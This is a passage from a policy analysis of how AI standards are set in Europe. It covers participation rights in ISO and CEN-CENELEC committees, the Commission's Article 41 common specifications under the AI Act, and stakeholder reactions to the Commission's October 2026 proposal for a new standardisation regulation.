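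Proposal rights have achieved little by themselves. ETUC already has them at SC 42 but has made no known proposal on working life. Voting rights would matter in close ballots. If 19 of 30 national bodies support a proposal, it fails with 63 per cent. If four societal organisations also voted in favour, it would pass with 23 of 34 votes, or 68 per cent. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a societal organisation, and an industry-funded group might claim to speak for consumers.

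ISO tried broader participation for ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, published in 2010. Experts from 99 countries took part in six groups, which included industry, labour, consumers and non-governmental organisations. The process took about five years and produced guidance that sets no requirements. National bodies kept the final vote. Wider participation got a contested subject onto ISO's agenda, but it also led to a weaker document.

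Guaranteeing a ballot on any complete proposal from a recognised societal body would be better than giving that body a vote on everyone else's proposals. National bodies could still reject the proposal, but their refusal would be recorded.

For European subjects, the Commission could achieve more by changing its requests. Adding energy to the existing ten subjects would make a large, late programme even larger, but a separate request for a short reporting standard could have its own drafters and timetable. A request that was too narrow would again leave subjects out, because JTC 21's pause excludes anything not directly linked to a request.

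### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts in place of a harmonised standard, and they give the same presumption of conformity. Article 41 of the AI Act allows them only after the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. It also requires that no standard has been cited and that none is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and member states vote on the text.

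CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so whether the Commission can use Article 41 for subjects such as bias and cybersecurity depends largely on what counts as a reasonable period. It can't use Article 41 for general-purpose models, because it never requested a standard for them. Leaving them out in June 2025 therefore ruled out both the usual route of a requested standard and the Article 41 fallback.

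Experience with medical devices suggests that the Commission isn't always quicker than a committee. EU law gave the Commission until May 2021 to adopt common specifications for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, but it didn't adopt them until December 2022.

Common specifications have drawn other objections. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), points to an unresolved copyright problem that affects whether they can be both accessible and compatible with international standards. If the Commission can't reuse an ISO text, for instance, it may have to write something different, and exporters would then face two sets of rules. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, also criticised them in 2024, as it recalls in *Standardisation in the context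 of European policy objectives*.

Common specifications do have an advantage for outsiders, because the Commission normally publishes drafts of them for comment and everybody knows who is responsible for the result. Common specifications make sense as a fallback that the Commission is prepared to use.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission's proposal COM(2026) 780, which would replace the standardisation regulation, reached the Dutch government on 6 October 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). An official had told a hearing in March that the revision was central to the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy (EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026)). The changes mostly aim to speed up standardisation, and they would give most of the new power to the Commission.

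The Commission would gain more choice over who starts the work. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from a Greek organisation for open technologies, explains that the Commission could send requests to designated bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that other bodies could contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised. For AI, this might bring in specialists in dangerous capabilities who don't want to spend years in JTC 21. But a specialised body may consist mainly of the companies that a standard is meant to restrain, so the conditions for designation will matter a great deal.

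The proposal would also make standards easier to replace. It describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure" and would allow more use of outside technical specifications and of interim documents that support conformity while a full standard is in progress. Companies would get help sooner, but a modest interim document could protect its supporters against a stricter standard later, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

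To speed up the work, the Commission also wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. Deadlines can cause subjects to be left out, as happened with the postponed risk catalogue. Combined with a fallback, they would also give the Commission more leverage, because a committee that ran late could lose the subject.

Societal groups and small firms would get stronger guarantees of participation, but neither account mentions a right for them to put a subject to a vote. Three small-business organisations, Small Business Standards (SBS), SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, fear a narrower role. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they object that the text seems to confine their representatives to work supporting EU legislation, "in the development of requested standards and standardisation deliverables". This apparent limit is the most worrying part of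 the proposal for anyone who wants to widen the agenda, because if EU funding followed it, ANEC and ETUC might have no grant money for raising a subject that the Commission had not requested, or for attending SC 42.

The small-business groups also warn that the proposal's guarantee of free access to standards developed under EU law could take money away from experts' participation. They welcomed the possibility of citing technical specifications, which could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner. On 3 December they followed up with SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which calls for stronger representation.

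Large industry and the standards bodies said what they wanted before the text appeared. In *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), the German industry federation BDI asked for targeted changes that preserve the system's strengths. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the regulation together with the EU's general laws on products and market surveillance, so that the three are consistent.

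Supporters of open-source software responded most warmly to the proposal, which they expect to make standards work easier to access. Adach welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technologies. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ also welcomed it, but wants common specifications to remain a last resort. It points out that Omnibus IV, a separate package of product legislation, proposes a different procedure for them. The Council's comparison of the negotiating texts, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists seven regulations that one part of the package would amend, including the gas appliances regulation but not the AI Act. The maker of a boiler with an AI safety control might therefore have to follow common specifications adopted under two different procedures.

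The proposal's most useful change for agenda control is a duty to publish who took part in developing each standard. The lists would settle the dispute over JTC 21's membership if they included experts' employers and consultants' clients. But there would be no list for a subject that never becomes a standard. Parliament and the Council, which must now examine the proposal, could fill that gap by requiring each committee to publish the proposals it rejected or postponed, with its reasons and a date for reconsidering them.
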